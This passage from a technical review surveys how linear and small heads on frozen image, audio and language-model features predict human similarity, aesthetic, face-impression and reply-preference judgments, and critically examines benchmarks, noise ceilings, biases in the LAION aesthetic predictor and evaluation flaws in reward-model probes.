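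LASI's scores on the six BAPPS test sets average 68.4%, against 68.9% for frozen AlexNet and 69.8% for LPIPS. LASI scores 77.6% on artificial damage, higher than frozen AlexNet, and 63.8% on the real programs, about a point lower than frozen AlexNet. On the same-or-different test, LASI does better than LPIPS on ordinary damage and worse on damage from neural networks.

This weakens Zhang and colleagues' conclusion. A metric that uses no other images cannot have learned anything about the structure of the world, yet it predicts these choices almost as well. BAPPS patches are so small that the judgments may depend mostly on local texture. Severo and colleagues themselves ask whether BAPPS is a valid benchmark beyond small patches.

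LASI and LPIPS have almost equal scores but do not compute the same thing. Severo and colleagues looked for pairs of images that one metric places at the same distance from a reference, although one image is visibly closer to it. They found such pairs for both metrics. The faulty images for LPIPS had smooth artefacts, while those for LASI had artefacts resembling the pattern of neighbouring pixels that LASI uses.

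The link between recognizing objects and judging patches is also weaker than it seemed in 2018. Among the AlexNet-like networks of Zhang and colleagues, better classifiers also tended to predict people's choices better, with a correlation of 0.64. Severo and colleagues cite a later paper by Manoj Kumar and others, *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022), in which more accurate classifiers could be worse at predicting people's judgments.

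### Whole images: NIGHTS and DreamSim

A 64-pixel patch is too small to show pose, layout or the number of objects. For *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) therefore collected judgments of whole images in a dataset called NIGHTS. They gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the same short prompt several times, such as "An image of a" followed by a category name from ImageNet or another labelled collection. The resulting images show the same kind of thing but differ in pose, viewpoint, colour, style or layout. People saw these images in triplets, each with a reference and two variations, and chose the variation more similar to the reference.

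Fu and colleagues wanted judgments that are almost automatic and shared by everyone, so they filtered the triplets repeatedly and kept those on which different people made the same choice. The final dataset has 20,019 triplets. *DiffSim* (2024), which tests another similarity metric, reports that 2,120 of them are in the test set.

On NIGHTS, zero-shot scores from large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINO (which learned from images without labels) beat LPIPS and the other standard metrics. Fu and colleagues then trained the backbones on the human judgments with LoRA to produce DreamSim, which matches people's choices on 96.16% of the triplets. Because LoRA adapts the backbones, this score does not measure how well a light head could do on the same data. DreamSim is more sensitive to colour and layout than the frozen models, and it depends more on foreground objects than the older metrics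 do.

The difference between 96% on NIGHTS and 70% on BAPPS doesn't measure progress, because filtering NIGHTS for agreement removed the triplets on which people differ and raised the noise ceiling to nearly 100%. *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) is a better test of DreamSim on ordinary pairs of images. It collected new choices between images from three generators, and the highest possible score was about 80%, as in BAPPS. A slight variant of DreamSim did best, at 69.3 to 71.5%, which is about two thirds of the way from guessing to the ceiling, much like LPIPS on patches. The best zero-shot score, from a large CLIP model, was on average 2.0 points lower. Outside its own dataset, then, DreamSim gained about as much from training on human judgments as LPIPS did from its learned weights. These tests use ordinary images, while *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust)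 Perceptual Metrics* (2025) addresses the weakness of such metrics to adversarial perturbations.

### Similarity between kinds of object

The images in a THINGS triplet usually have little in common visually. To pick the odd one out from a dog, a carrot and a spoon, a person must decide which relations between them matter. The noise ceiling for predicting people's choices is about 67%, and guessing gives 33%.

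For the linear version of this task, Muttenthaler and colleagues multiply every image's features x by the same square matrix W. The similarity of two images is the dot product of Wx₁ and Wx₂. W can stretch the directions in feature space that matter to people, shrink the others and mix features. For a backbone with 768 features, W has 589,824 entries, so this light head is about 500 times the size of the one in LPIPS. They fit W by maximizing the likelihood of people's choices, with a penalty on large entries, and test it only on triplets of images that do not appear in the training triplets.

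This head, a trained matrix, raises the score of CLIP's ViT-L/14 backbone from 46.7% zero-shot to 60.1%, according to *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*. Those scores are 40% and 79% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. The best networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested reached 60 to 61.5%.

It isn't clear how much of the remaining gap is due to the backbones. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare them with VICE, which does not take the images as input. It gives each image its own list of numbers and fits these lists directly to people's choices. VICE reaches about 64%, though it has the advantage of being fitted to choices about the same images it is tested on. The features thus score at least 2.5 points below VICE, which is itself 3 points short of the ceiling.

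### What predicts a good score

Across the networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested, ImageNet accuracy correlated only weakly with accuracy on the odd-one-out task. The correlation was 0.099 zero-shot and 0.222 with trained matrices. The training objective and the training data made a consistent difference, but network size and architecture did not. With a trained matrix, the networks that did best had learned from images with captions or from very large and varied labelled collections.

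*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* suggests why. To classify ImageNet pictures, a network has to separate a thousand classes, but it can arrange them in any way. Tabby cats can end up closer to raccoons than to other cats without increasing the loss. Training on captions has a similar limitation. It pulls an image towards its own caption and pushes it away from others, but once two groups of images are far apart, the exact distance between them hardly affects the loss. The odd-one-out task depends on these large distances.

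More data of the same kind may not help much either. The networks that learned from captions were trained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, but their scores with trained matrices were almost the same. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded in 2022 that larger datasets alone were unlikely to close the gap.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also looked at which concepts the features capture. VICE's lists have 45 dimensions, and most correspond to something recognizable, such as food, animals or vehicles. The researchers kept only the triplets that VICE predicts correctly, so that a perfect score was possible, and sorted them by the dimension that best accounts for the similarity of the chosen pair. Networks did well on food and animals but poorly on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty, especially if they had been trained only on ImageNet. The caption-trained networks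 did much better on sports.

A trained matrix can change how the networks rank on a single concept. On vehicles, the caption-trained networks had some of the worst zero-shot scores, but with trained matrices they were among the best on almost every concept. Their features contained the information about vehicles, but cosine similarity gave it too little weight. A matrix cannot fix every weakness this way. When Muttenthaler and colleagues used linear regression to predict the VICE dimensions from the features, the fit was good for the dimensions that matter most to people's choices but worse for less important ones.

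### Changing similarity without damaging the features

A matrix that fits the odd-one-out choices may damage the features for other purposes. The THINGS triplets are drawn at random from the whole collection, so they contain a lot of information about whether a dog is more like a cat or a candelabra, but almost none about which breeds of dog are alike. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* found that only 12.2% of ImageNet test images kept the same nearest neighbour under the ordinary trained matrix.

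The paper's remedy, gLocal, adds two terms to the loss. One penalizes differences between W and a multiple of the identity matrix, which would leave all relative similarities unchanged. The other penalizes changes that the transformation makes to each ImageNet image's similarities to the other images, mainly its close neighbours. With gLocal, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour.

| CLIP ViT-L/14 features | Odd-one-out accuracy | Classification from 5 examples | Anomaly detection |
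|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7 | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| Ordinary trained matrix | 60.1 | 47.6 | 92.8 |
| gLocal | 60.1 | 69.9 | 95.2 |

The last two columns are averages over several tasks. The ordinary matrix lowers classification scores by 20 points, while gLocal raises them by 2 and predicts the human choices equally well. gLocal did not consistently improve networks trained only on ImageNet, perhaps because their features lack the concepts people use to group objects.

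*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach beyond light heads with a method called AligNet. The method fits a transformation to the THINGS choices, uses the transformed network to simulate human choices for a much larger set of ImageNet triplets, and then trains the weights of other backbones on the simulated choices. The adapted networks group objects more as people do, and training them doesn't require millions of new human judgments.

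### Asking a chat model instead

Researchers can also ask a chat model that accepts images to rate how similar two pictures are. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, did this for all 64,620 pairs of 360 photographs of rocks. They compared the ratings with people's and with distances between the frozen features of CLIP models and image classifiers. When they averaged over the 30 types of rock, the chat models' ratings correlated best with people's, followed by the distances from CLIP and then those from the classifiers.

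The largest difference was in hue. For people and for each model, Sanders and colleagues arranged the rocks in an eight-dimensional space where distances matched the similarities, then rotated each model's space to line up with people's. On the axis from red to green, the correlation with people was 0.75 for the chat model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 0.09 for a CLIP model and 0.009 for a classifier. CLIP's features may still contain information about hue, because the comparison used raw distances and a trained head might have given hue more weight. GPT-4o's correlation on that axis was only 0.32 in eight dimensions but rose to 0.80 in ten, so the information was present but spread across dimensions.

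A chat model also lets the user say what kind of similarity they mean. LPIPS and a fixed matrix give the same answer whether the user cares about colour or shape. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), people picked the odd one out of three synthetic images, comparing either a named aspect or overall similarity. The researchers also trained a metric that takes the aspect as a text prompt. Triplets drawn at random from a large image collection are of little use for this, because one image often differs from the other two in every respect and people pick it whichever aspect they compare. The researchers therefore looked for triplets whose differences are neither obvious nor negligible.

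### Does the best fit identify the right model?

Cognitive scientists also use these scores to compare how networks represent objects. If one network's features predict people's choices better than another's, they take this as evidence that the first network represents objects more as people do. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested whether this inference works when each network gets its own trained matrix.

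For each of 20 networks that differ in architecture and training, they fitted a matrix to 4.5 million THINGS choices. This table shows the average results across the networks as the matrix becomes less constrained.

| Matrix W | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest network |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 43.2 | 36.9–53.7 |
| One weight per feature | 49.4 | 39.9–55.8 |
| 30 weighted sums of the features | 55.7 | 51.2–59.4 |
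| Full square matrix | 55.5 | 50.7–59.6 |

Reweighting the features and mixing them each give half of the improvement. The full matrix does no better than thirty mixtures. Differences in accuracy between the networks also shrink. A ViT-L/16 trained on class labels leads a CLIP model trained on captions by 5.9 points in zero-shot accuracy, but with full matrices, CLIP leads by 0.3 points.

Nobody knows which network is the right one for real data, so Avitan and Golan simulated data from a known network. They chose one of the 20 fitted networks and treated it as the person. For each new triplet, they drew one of the three possible answers at random, using the probabilities the network gave them. They first adjusted how sharp these probabilities were, so that the simulated answers would be as variable as real ones. In the THINGS data, a person agrees with the majority of the others 67.8% of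 the time, and each simulated person matched this figure.

Avitan and Golan then tested how well each of the 20 networks predicted the simulated answers. For each network, they fitted a new matrix to the training triplets, without using the one learned from people, and scored its predictions on triplets of images not used in training. If the method works, the network that generated the answers should predict them best. Avitan and Golan repeated the test with every network as the generator, 30 random draws of triplets and 18 training set sizes, for 10,800 simulations in all.

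With a few thousand training triplets, the comparison correctly identified the network that generated the data less than 20% of the time, where a random pick would be right 5% of the time. With 100,000 triplets, which Avitan and Golan call typical of small-scale experiments, it was still right less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, accuracy stayed below 80%, and when they added ten more networks, it levelled off near 70%. Identifying only the type of training objective or architecture was little more reliable. In the larger set of networks, the one selected had the same type of training objective as the generator in 73.7% of cases, and the same type of architecture in 70.3%.

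A network can lose at predicting its own answers because its matrix has to be estimated again from noisy data. If its features start out far from the human arrangement, it needs a drastic transformation, and the new fit may not recover all of it. A rival that starts closer needs a smaller change. Avitan and Golan found in a regression that networks were more likely to lose on their own answers the more the original fit to human data had changed them, and the more dimensions their transformed features varied along. The most frequent false winner, OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 backbone, had changed the least of all 20 networks in the fit to human data, and its transformed features varied along the fewest dimensions.

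Avitan and Golan made all the matrices the same size by keeping only each network's 500 most important feature dimensions. Recovery did not improve, so differences in matrix size do not explain the result. Restricting the matrix improves recovery but makes predictions less accurate. Zero-shot scores identify the generator more reliably than fitted scores, but they are the worst at predicting people's judgments.

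These simulations cover one task, and the exact percentages depend on the 20 networks. They still seriously weaken the claim that a network sees as people do because it scored highest in such a comparison. The simulated comparison was easier than a real one because the true model was always among the candidates, whereas in a real experiment the true model is the human visual system, which is never among them. A high score after fitting shows that the features contain the information people's choices depend on. It is weak evidence that the network organizes this information as people do, since most of that organization may come from the fitted matrix.

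None of this makes the predictions less accurate. Accuracy on unseen images is measured directly, without assuming anything about how the network or the person arrives at an answer. In the simulations, a wrong network won because it predicted the unseen answers best, so someone who wanted only predictions would have been right to choose it.

That reasoning applies to new images of the same kind as the old ones. The ordinary matrix and gLocal score equally on THINGS but give different nearest neighbours for most ImageNet images, so two heads with equal scores can make very different predictions on other images. Avitan and Golan recommend testing networks on images unlike the training data, and on triplets chosen because the fitted networks make different predictions about them. Such triplets would show which network better matches human judgments and which head is safer to use on unfamiliar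 images.

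## Ratings of beauty, feeling and other qualities

A head that predicts how beautiful a photograph is takes a single image, rather than a pair, and returns a number. Researchers usually train it on the average rating that a group of people gave each image. Psychologists fit such heads to study what people's reactions depend on, and engineers use them to sort billions of pictures.

### Feelings about photographs

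Conwell and colleagues asked how well a network trained only for vision can predict what people feel when they look at a picture. Their main collection, OASIS, has 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. 822 people rated the photographs for arousal and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is), and another 751 rated them for beauty. A second collection, the Vessel dataset, has more than 500 pictures of artworks, faces, landscapes and buildings, rated only for beauty.

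They computed features at every layer of 180 networks and compressed the longest feature lists to 5,830 numbers each, using a random linear map that roughly preserves the distances between images. For each image, they used ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights) to fit a head to all the other images, then predicted the rating of the one left out. The table gives averages over 72 networks trained to name the objects in ImageNet photographs, using each network's best layer.

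| Ratings | Correlation of head with average rating | Correlation of one rater with the others' average | Reliability of the average | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal (OASIS) | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 51% |
| Valence (OASIS) | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 45% |
| Beauty (OASIS) | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 57% |
| Beauty (Vessel) | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 61% |

The paper gives the single-rater figures for valence and beauty the other way round. This looks like a mistake, because Conwell and colleagues also report that the average network was closer to the group's ratings than 74% of raters on beauty but only 17% on valence. On the Vessel pictures, the average network came closer to the group's ratings than any single rater did.

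The percentages in the last column are a little too high because Conwell and colleagues divide by the square of the reliability instead of the reliability, which is larger. The measured averages contain noise, so even a model that exactly predicted the average each picture would get from an unlimited number of raters would have a squared correlation with the measured averages equal to their reliability. Dividing by the reliability lowers the OASIS figures by at most two points, but it lowers the Vessel figure from 61% to about 52%.

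Pretraining mattered far more for these ratings than for the small patches in BAPPS, where LASI did nearly as well without it. Conwell and colleagues compared each of the 72 networks with a copy that had random weights, and no copy predicted any rating better than its trained version. Accuracy also rose with depth. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.42 higher at the last layer than at the first, so the heads probably rely more on what a picture shows than on its edges and colours. Networks pretrained on ImageNet pictures without category labels did as well as those pretrained with them.

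The best network trained on images alone explained 73% of the explainable variance, averaged over the four sets of ratings, and the best CLIP model explained 87%. CLIP learned from captions, but its advantage could also come from the amount of training data, which included 400 million images. In a fairer test, Conwell and colleagues compared networks trained on the same 15 million images. Learning from captions instead of images alone added four or five percentage points for the small and large networks and nothing for the medium one. Combining both kinds of training added another 12 points for the large network, and OpenAI's CLIP was still 12 points better. Captions may also help because some of them state the judgment directly, as in "a beautiful sunset". *Projecting Beauty* (2026) describes a separate study of beauty ratings in which visual features accounted for most of the explained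 variance and language added comparatively little.

Art was the hardest category to predict. The 72 networks' predictions had an average correlation of 0.45 with beauty ratings for artworks and 0.88 for faces. Most of this difference probably comes from the raters, who agreed much less about art. One person's ratings correlated with the others' average at 0.28 for art and 0.58 for landscapes. CLIP seemed to do much better on art, accounting for 92% of the explainable variance, but the 95% interval runs from 64% to 120%, which is above the possible maximum of 100%.

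Heads trained on one kind of picture often failed on another. A head fitted to landscapes in one collection predicted the beauty of landscapes in the other with a correlation of about 0.46. Across all the OASIS categories, the average correlation was 0.31 for a head fitted to the Vessel landscapes and 0.06 for one fitted to faces. In these features, the beauty of a face seems to have little in common with the beauty of a photograph of something else.

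Conwell and colleagues conclude that perception may shape feelings far more than many psychological theories suggest. The regressions are weaker evidence for this than they appear from the percentages. If a network separates snakes from puppies, a head can learn from the ratings that people dislike the snake, whether the dislike comes from seeing it, from a racing heart or from thinking about venom. The results do show that people's average feeling about a picture depends largely on what is visible in it.

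### First impressions of faces

In *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) fitted the same kind of head to first impressions of faces. They used the network StyleGAN2 to generate 1,004 realistic faces of people who do not exist. Mechanical Turk workers rated the faces on 34 attributes, such as trustworthy, smart, attractive and old. Each worker used a slider to rate 100 faces on a single attribute, and at least 30 workers rated each face on each attribute, which gave over a million judgments.

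The features here come from StyleGAN2, an image generator, instead of a network that recognizes images. StyleGAN2 draws each face from an internal list of 512 numbers. Peterson and colleagues had generated the faces themselves, so they already had the list for each one. For each attribute, they used ridge regression to fit a weighted sum of the 512 numbers to the average ratings.

For most attributes, the head predicted between 50% and 80% of the variance in the average ratings of new faces. It did worst on how typical or familiar a face looked and on whether the person looked gay. Familiarity was hard to predict because people disagreed about it, presumably because they know different faces. For some ethnic attributes, such as "Black", raters agreed well, but the head fell further short of the ceiling set by their agreement. Peterson and colleagues suspect that the stimuli were the cause,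 because StyleGAN2 produced too few Black faces.

They write that accuracy approaches the reliability of the raters, but the ceiling they compare it with is too low. They split each face's ratings at random into two halves and square the correlation between the halves' averages. If the halves correlate at 0.8, this gives a ceiling of 64%. But a model that predicted the true averages perfectly would then explain about 89% of the variance in the full group's average ratings, so the heads have more room to improve than the comparison suggests. More data would help, since accuracy was still rising at 1,000 faces for every attribute except how masculine or feminine a face looked.

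Peterson and colleagues also tested the heads by changing faces. Adding a multiple of a head's weights to a face's 512 numbers raises its predicted rating, and StyleGAN2 can then generate the altered face. In 20 experiments with 1,000 new participants, they shifted artificial and real faces up or down by half a standard deviation on one of ten attributes. People's ratings moved in the intended direction in every experiment except the one on the familiarity of real faces. This is better evidence than prediction alone, since a head can predict well from features that merely accompany the ones people respond to. But it does not isolate the cause, because one shift can change several things. For example, making a face look smarter sometimes also gave it glasses.

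Predicting new raters' judgments of new faces is a harder test. *Capturing variability in children's faces* compared the heads' predictions with fresh ratings of 500 artificial children's faces. The correlations were 0.61 for happiness and for gender but only 0.32 for age, partly because the children's ages spanned a narrow range. *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces* fitted ridge regressions to studio portraits and tested them on other sets of faces, including everyday photographs. Heads on features from an object-recognition network were sensitive to superficial cues such as colour and hairstyle, but those on features from a face-identification network were not specific to the judgment they were meant to predict.

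Peterson and colleagues stress that the ratings record shared stereotypes and may have nothing to do with what a person is like, so none of these heads measures character. Their raters came from an American crowdsourcing site and were about 70% White, so the heads predict the impressions of that group.

### CLIP and photography contests

Engineers mostly fit aesthetic heads to AVA, a set of roughly 250,000 photographs from the contest site dpchallenge.com. The site's members scored them from 1 to 10, and each photograph received about 210 votes on average.

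In *CLIP knows image aesthetics* (2022), Hentschel and colleagues tried two ways of predicting these scores from CLIP. The first trains no head and compares the image with text prompts that describe good or bad pictures. "Outstanding" and "horrible" worked well as the contrasting words, and averaging 2,000 prompts into two vectors, one for each word, improved the results. The second is a linear probe. Hentschel and colleagues expected CLIP's features to suit it better than those of an ImageNet classifier, because objects can be classified without information about lighting and contrast, whereas the captions CLIP learns from often describe more than the object.

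*On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) supports this. It reports rank correlations with the average AVA scores for two architectures trained with and without captions.

| Backbone | Linear head | Nonlinear head | Whole network tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.589 | 0.628 | 0.672 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.609 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.700 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.710 | 0.730 | 0.700 |

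A linear head on frozen CLIP features predicts contest scores better than either of the networks trained without captions, even when those networks are tuned. Tuning CLIP does not improve its predictions. But on KonIQ-10k, a set of photographs with natural distortions such as blur that people rated for technical quality, tuning raised the correlation for both CLIP models from about 0.80 to about 0.90. Frozen CLIP features thus seem to hold most of the information a network can use to predict contest scores, but they lack some information about distortions.

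CLIP also does well on art, fashion and landscapes. It was the best backbone that *XPASS-Vis* (2026) tested for predicting their average ratings, with a rank correlation of about 0.71. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) fitted linear probes to newer models that accept images and text, and found the overall score easier to predict than most of the individual attributes.

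### The two probes at OpenAI

Ramesh and colleagues at OpenAI adapted their AVA probe from a method that Katherine Crowson posted on Twitter as RiversHaveWings (2021). Crowson had fitted a linear regression to CLIP features of the AVA training photographs and found that the resulting direction could also be used to make generated pictures more attractive. Ramesh and colleagues used their version to score aesthetic quality automatically. GPT-3 wrote 512 captions for imaginary artworks, the image generator produced four pictures for each, and the measure of aesthetic quality was the probe's average score over all 2,048 pictures. Many of these pictures were paintings and illustrations, although the probe was trained on contest photographs.

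The second probe predicts which of two images a person will choose. It is a logistic regression on feature differences, fitted to 15,000 pairwise choices. Ramesh and colleagues used it to tune their generator's settings for photorealism before they paid people to compare its pictures with those of GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI generator. People judged the new generator's pictures more realistic 48.9% of the time, plus or minus 3.1 points. The paper does not report how often either probe agreed with people on new images, so it is hard to know how far to trust the scores.

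### The LAION aesthetic predictor

Schuhmann built the LAION predictor to find attractive pictures in LAION-5B, a collection of over five billion captioned images from the web. The first version was a linear head on CLIP features, trained on 5,000 ratings (4,000, according to LAION's dataset page) from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), a set of AI-generated images that users had scored from 1 to 10. For the second version, Schuhmann added more of SAC, the AVA photographs and a new set of images containing logos. Some small nonlinear heads had a lower error on the ratings, but he chose a linear one because he liked its ranking of LAION-5B best.

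Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where the ratings came from.

| | AVA | SAC | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Raters | Members of an English-language photography site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |

Fifty people gave 87% of the SAC ratings. Schuhmann included each dataset once, so a generated picture that one person had rated counted as much as a photograph with 210 votes. SAC users scored a picture by itself, whereas AVA voters judged how well a photograph met the theme of a contest. Photographs in contests on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores, so the head may have learned to score gloomy subjects lower.

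People mainly use the predictor to filter training data. Schuhmann scored the LAION-5B images that have English captions and published subsets above several thresholds. About 600 million images scored at least 5, 12 million at least 6, and 625,000 at least 6.5. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, trained its first version on those scoring at least 5. According to Taylor and colleagues, companies have also used the predictor to select internal training data, and researchers often use it to grade the output of image generators. Ramesh and colleagues say that the production version of their generator was trained on images filtered for aesthetic quality, but they don't name the scorer. More recently, *Projecting Beauty* transfers scores from frozen image models onto three-dimensional scenes of cities and heritage sites, where human ratings are expensive.

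### Whose taste does it encode?

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Of the 177, 55 were by the Japanese printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige. No image from the museum's Islamic or Egyptian departments reached that score, nor did any of the 6,191 from the department that covers Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas.

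Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a preference for western and Japanese art. Part of it must be a preference for flat pictures over objects, as they acknowledge. Only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of any department. To separate culture from medium, one would have to compare works in the same medium across cultures, such as paintings with paintings.

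The bias towards realism is clearer. WikiArt, an online encyclopedia, supplied 81,444 images of mostly western art from the 1850s to the 1950s. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that scored at least 6.5. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, but to one of 762 by Picasso and none of the 479 by Dalí. None of 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or higher.

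Taylor and colleagues found that LAION images score above 6.5 more often than chance would predict when their captions mention women, and less often when they mention men or LGBTQ+ people. Captions are an imperfect guide to what a picture shows, and the pattern could come from the kinds of photograph whose captions mention women. Whatever its cause, the pattern affects any generator trained on the filtered images.

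The audit attributes these biases to the raters, who were mostly English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts, and to Schuhmann's reliance on his own taste when he chose the head and combined the datasets. That is plausible, but CLIP's features could also contribute. One could test this by fitting a separate head to each of the three datasets, and by fitting the same ratings on a different backbone.

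### Music, captions and text

Ratings of music are much scarcer. *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,301 ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, from 63 people for 1,676 pieces, nearly all AI-generated. The backbone is CLAP, which matches sounds with descriptions much as CLIP matches images with captions. The head is a kernel regression, which predicts a new piece's rating from its similarity to the rated pieces. Unlike a linear probe, it can fit curved relations between features and ratings.

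CLAP takes in ten seconds of sound at a time. Scoring several excerpts and averaging the scores worked better than averaging the features first. Bai and colleagues also scaled every excerpt to the same peak volume, because a generator trained on the score might otherwise learn to raise the score by changing the loudness.

On pieces held out from training, the head's predictions correlated with ratings at 0.58. Among pieces made from the same prompt, the rank correlation was 0.48. The rank correlation matters more for choosing between outputs, because a head can do well across prompts by learning which styles people like. Both figures may be slightly too high, because Bai and colleagues chose the head's settings on the same 250 or so pieces. They also report that an image scorer trained on about 16,000 rated pictures reached 0.61, so the music head did nearly as well with a tenth of the items.

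The zero-shot CLAP score, which is the cosine similarity between a piece and its prompt, did much worse. It correlated with the ratings at 0.19 overall and 0.14 within prompts. CLIPScore, a similar measure for images, takes the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for an image and for a caption, sets negative values to zero and multiplies by a constant. BERTScore compares a text with a reference text. It uses a language model's features to pair each token with the most similar token in the other text, then averages the similarities.

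All three scores measure how well two things match, which is only part of quality, since a dull tune can fit its prompt perfectly. Some newer zero-shot scorers prompt a model for a rating instead. *Undertone* (2026) prompts six models that accept images to rate a picture from 1 to 10. For each model, it averages the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gives it.

### The average and the individual

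An average over many raters can be very reliable even when the raters agree only weakly with each other. In the Vessel dataset, the averages have a reliability of 0.86, although one person's ratings correlate with everyone else's average at only 0.46. A head can therefore predict the averages accurately but predict any one person's preferences poorly.

Conwell and colleagues also fitted heads to individual OASIS raters, each of whom had seen about 224 pictures. For beauty, the correlation with that person's ratings averaged 0.43 and ranged from −0.08 to 0.67. People with typical tastes were easier to predict. The head for the group would probably have predicted individual ratings no worse. It correlates at 0.75 with the average rating, which correlates at about 0.64 with a single rater's ratings. If a person's departures from the average are unrelated to the head's predictions, the group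 head should correlate with that person's ratings at about 0.75 × 0.64, or 0.48. *Undertone* starts from other people's ratings and then adjusts to a person's own.

*Face evaluation*, a review of research on first impressions, argues that complex judgments depend on who is judging and on how particular people respond to particular faces, so models should describe individuals. Averaging also hides how much people disagree. Taylor and colleagues note that the AVA photographs that divided voters most tended to be unconventional. If half the voters score a photograph 2 and half score it 9, its average is 5.5, the same as for a photograph that everyone finds ordinary, and a head trained on averages learns to score them the same.

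## Preferences between responses

Each pair of replies in HH-RLHF has only one person's choice, whereas an AVA photograph has about 210 votes, so a head for written preferences has to predict single, noisy choices instead of a stable average. Human choices are expensive, so some researchers train heads on marks from stronger language models, or on errors they plant in good answers. They all report the percentage of pairs that the head ranks correctly, but the reply counted as better is not always the one a person chose.

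### Predicting a person's choice

The most direct test comes from Kirin. Its backbone, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, is a language model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token and was not trained as a reward model. The two texts in each HH-RLHF pair differ only in the last reply. Kirin ran both texts through the model, averaged the last pass's features over the final 384 tokens of each, and fitted a linear probe to the differences between these averages for 32,000 pairs.

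On 8,000 other pairs, the probe picked the person's choice 61.5% of the time. A small nonlinear network that scores each reply separately reached 64.9%. The network's input was a compressed version of the features, with 512 numbers instead of 2,048. A linear probe on the same input reached 62.5%, so about one point of the improvement comes from the input.

Reply length explains little of this. Always picking the longer reply gives 51.8% accuracy, and a regression on differences in length and in the overall size of the features gives 52.9%. These baselines rule out only the simplest shortcuts, since a head could still combine length with other cues.

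Most of the signal was probably present before Ouro's later training. A probe on the base version of Ouro reached 55.5% and one on the Thinking version reached 56.5%, a difference within the noise. Both results come from an earlier round of tests, which had a flaw that lowered all the scores.

Kirin's other probe, trained on single replies, ranks pairs almost as well. It correctly labeled only 54.9% of replies as chosen or rejected when it classified them one at a time, probably because scores are hard to compare between conversations.

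### Three controls

The first version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% for a larger evaluator and 84.5% for a linear probe. Both figures came from testing mistakes that could happen in any study of pairs.

The evaluator is a network with 4.7 million weights that takes both replies and returns a positive number to indicate that the first is better. Kirin had tested it with the preferred reply always first. A rerun of that test gave 94.9% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 19.2% when the replies were swapped. The evaluator's score is the sum of a part that depends on which reply is better and a part that favours whichever reply comes first. The second part averaged 1.26, so if the first part wrongly favours the rejected reply by 0.5, the total with the preferred reply first is −0.5 + 1.26 = 0.76, which counts as correct.

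Scoring each pair in both orders and subtracting one score from the other removes the order effect. The evaluator's accuracy is then 64.7%. For the first version, Kirin had checked 100 pairs in both orders and found a correlation of −0.94 between the two scores. That check could not reveal the order effect, because adding a constant to every score does not change the correlation.

The 84.5% resulted from how Kirin split the data. Each pair supplied two rows, the feature difference d and its mirror image −d with the opposite label. Kirin split the rows at random, so the test set contained mirror images of training rows. A linear probe without a constant term gives −d exactly the negative of its score for d, so if it classifies a training row correctly, it also classifies the mirror image correctly. Keeping both rows of a pair on the same side of the split avoids this problem.

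The same mistake lowered the single-reply probe's accuracy to 21.75%, far below chance. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set. The two texts share a conversation but have opposite labels, so the probe tended to give the test reply the other reply's label.

The third control concerns long conversations. In the second version of the paper, the software kept only the first 384 tokens of each text, which often cut off the final reply, the only part that differs between the two texts in a pair. As a result, 615 of the 8,000 test pairs had identical inputs. Another 34 pairs were identical before the cut, and the test counted all 649 as errors. A probe on all four passes scored 56.5% this way, or 60.6% if ties count as half right. The current tests keep the end of each text instead.

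### How good is 61.5%?

The HH-RLHF choices come from crowdworkers who chatted with Anthropic's models. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the workers saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. In conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one. They decided for themselves what "helpful", "honest" and "harmful" meant, and the researchers didn't expect them to check facts. The researchers selected workers for the quality of their writing, not for how well their choices agreed with anyone else's.

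The same paper reports the 63% agreement rate that others have treated as a limit for probes. This is how often Anthropic researchers agreed with the crowdworkers. The two groups may have had different standards, so the rate may reflect that difference as well as random noise, and the ceiling of about 75% estimated from it is only a rough guide.

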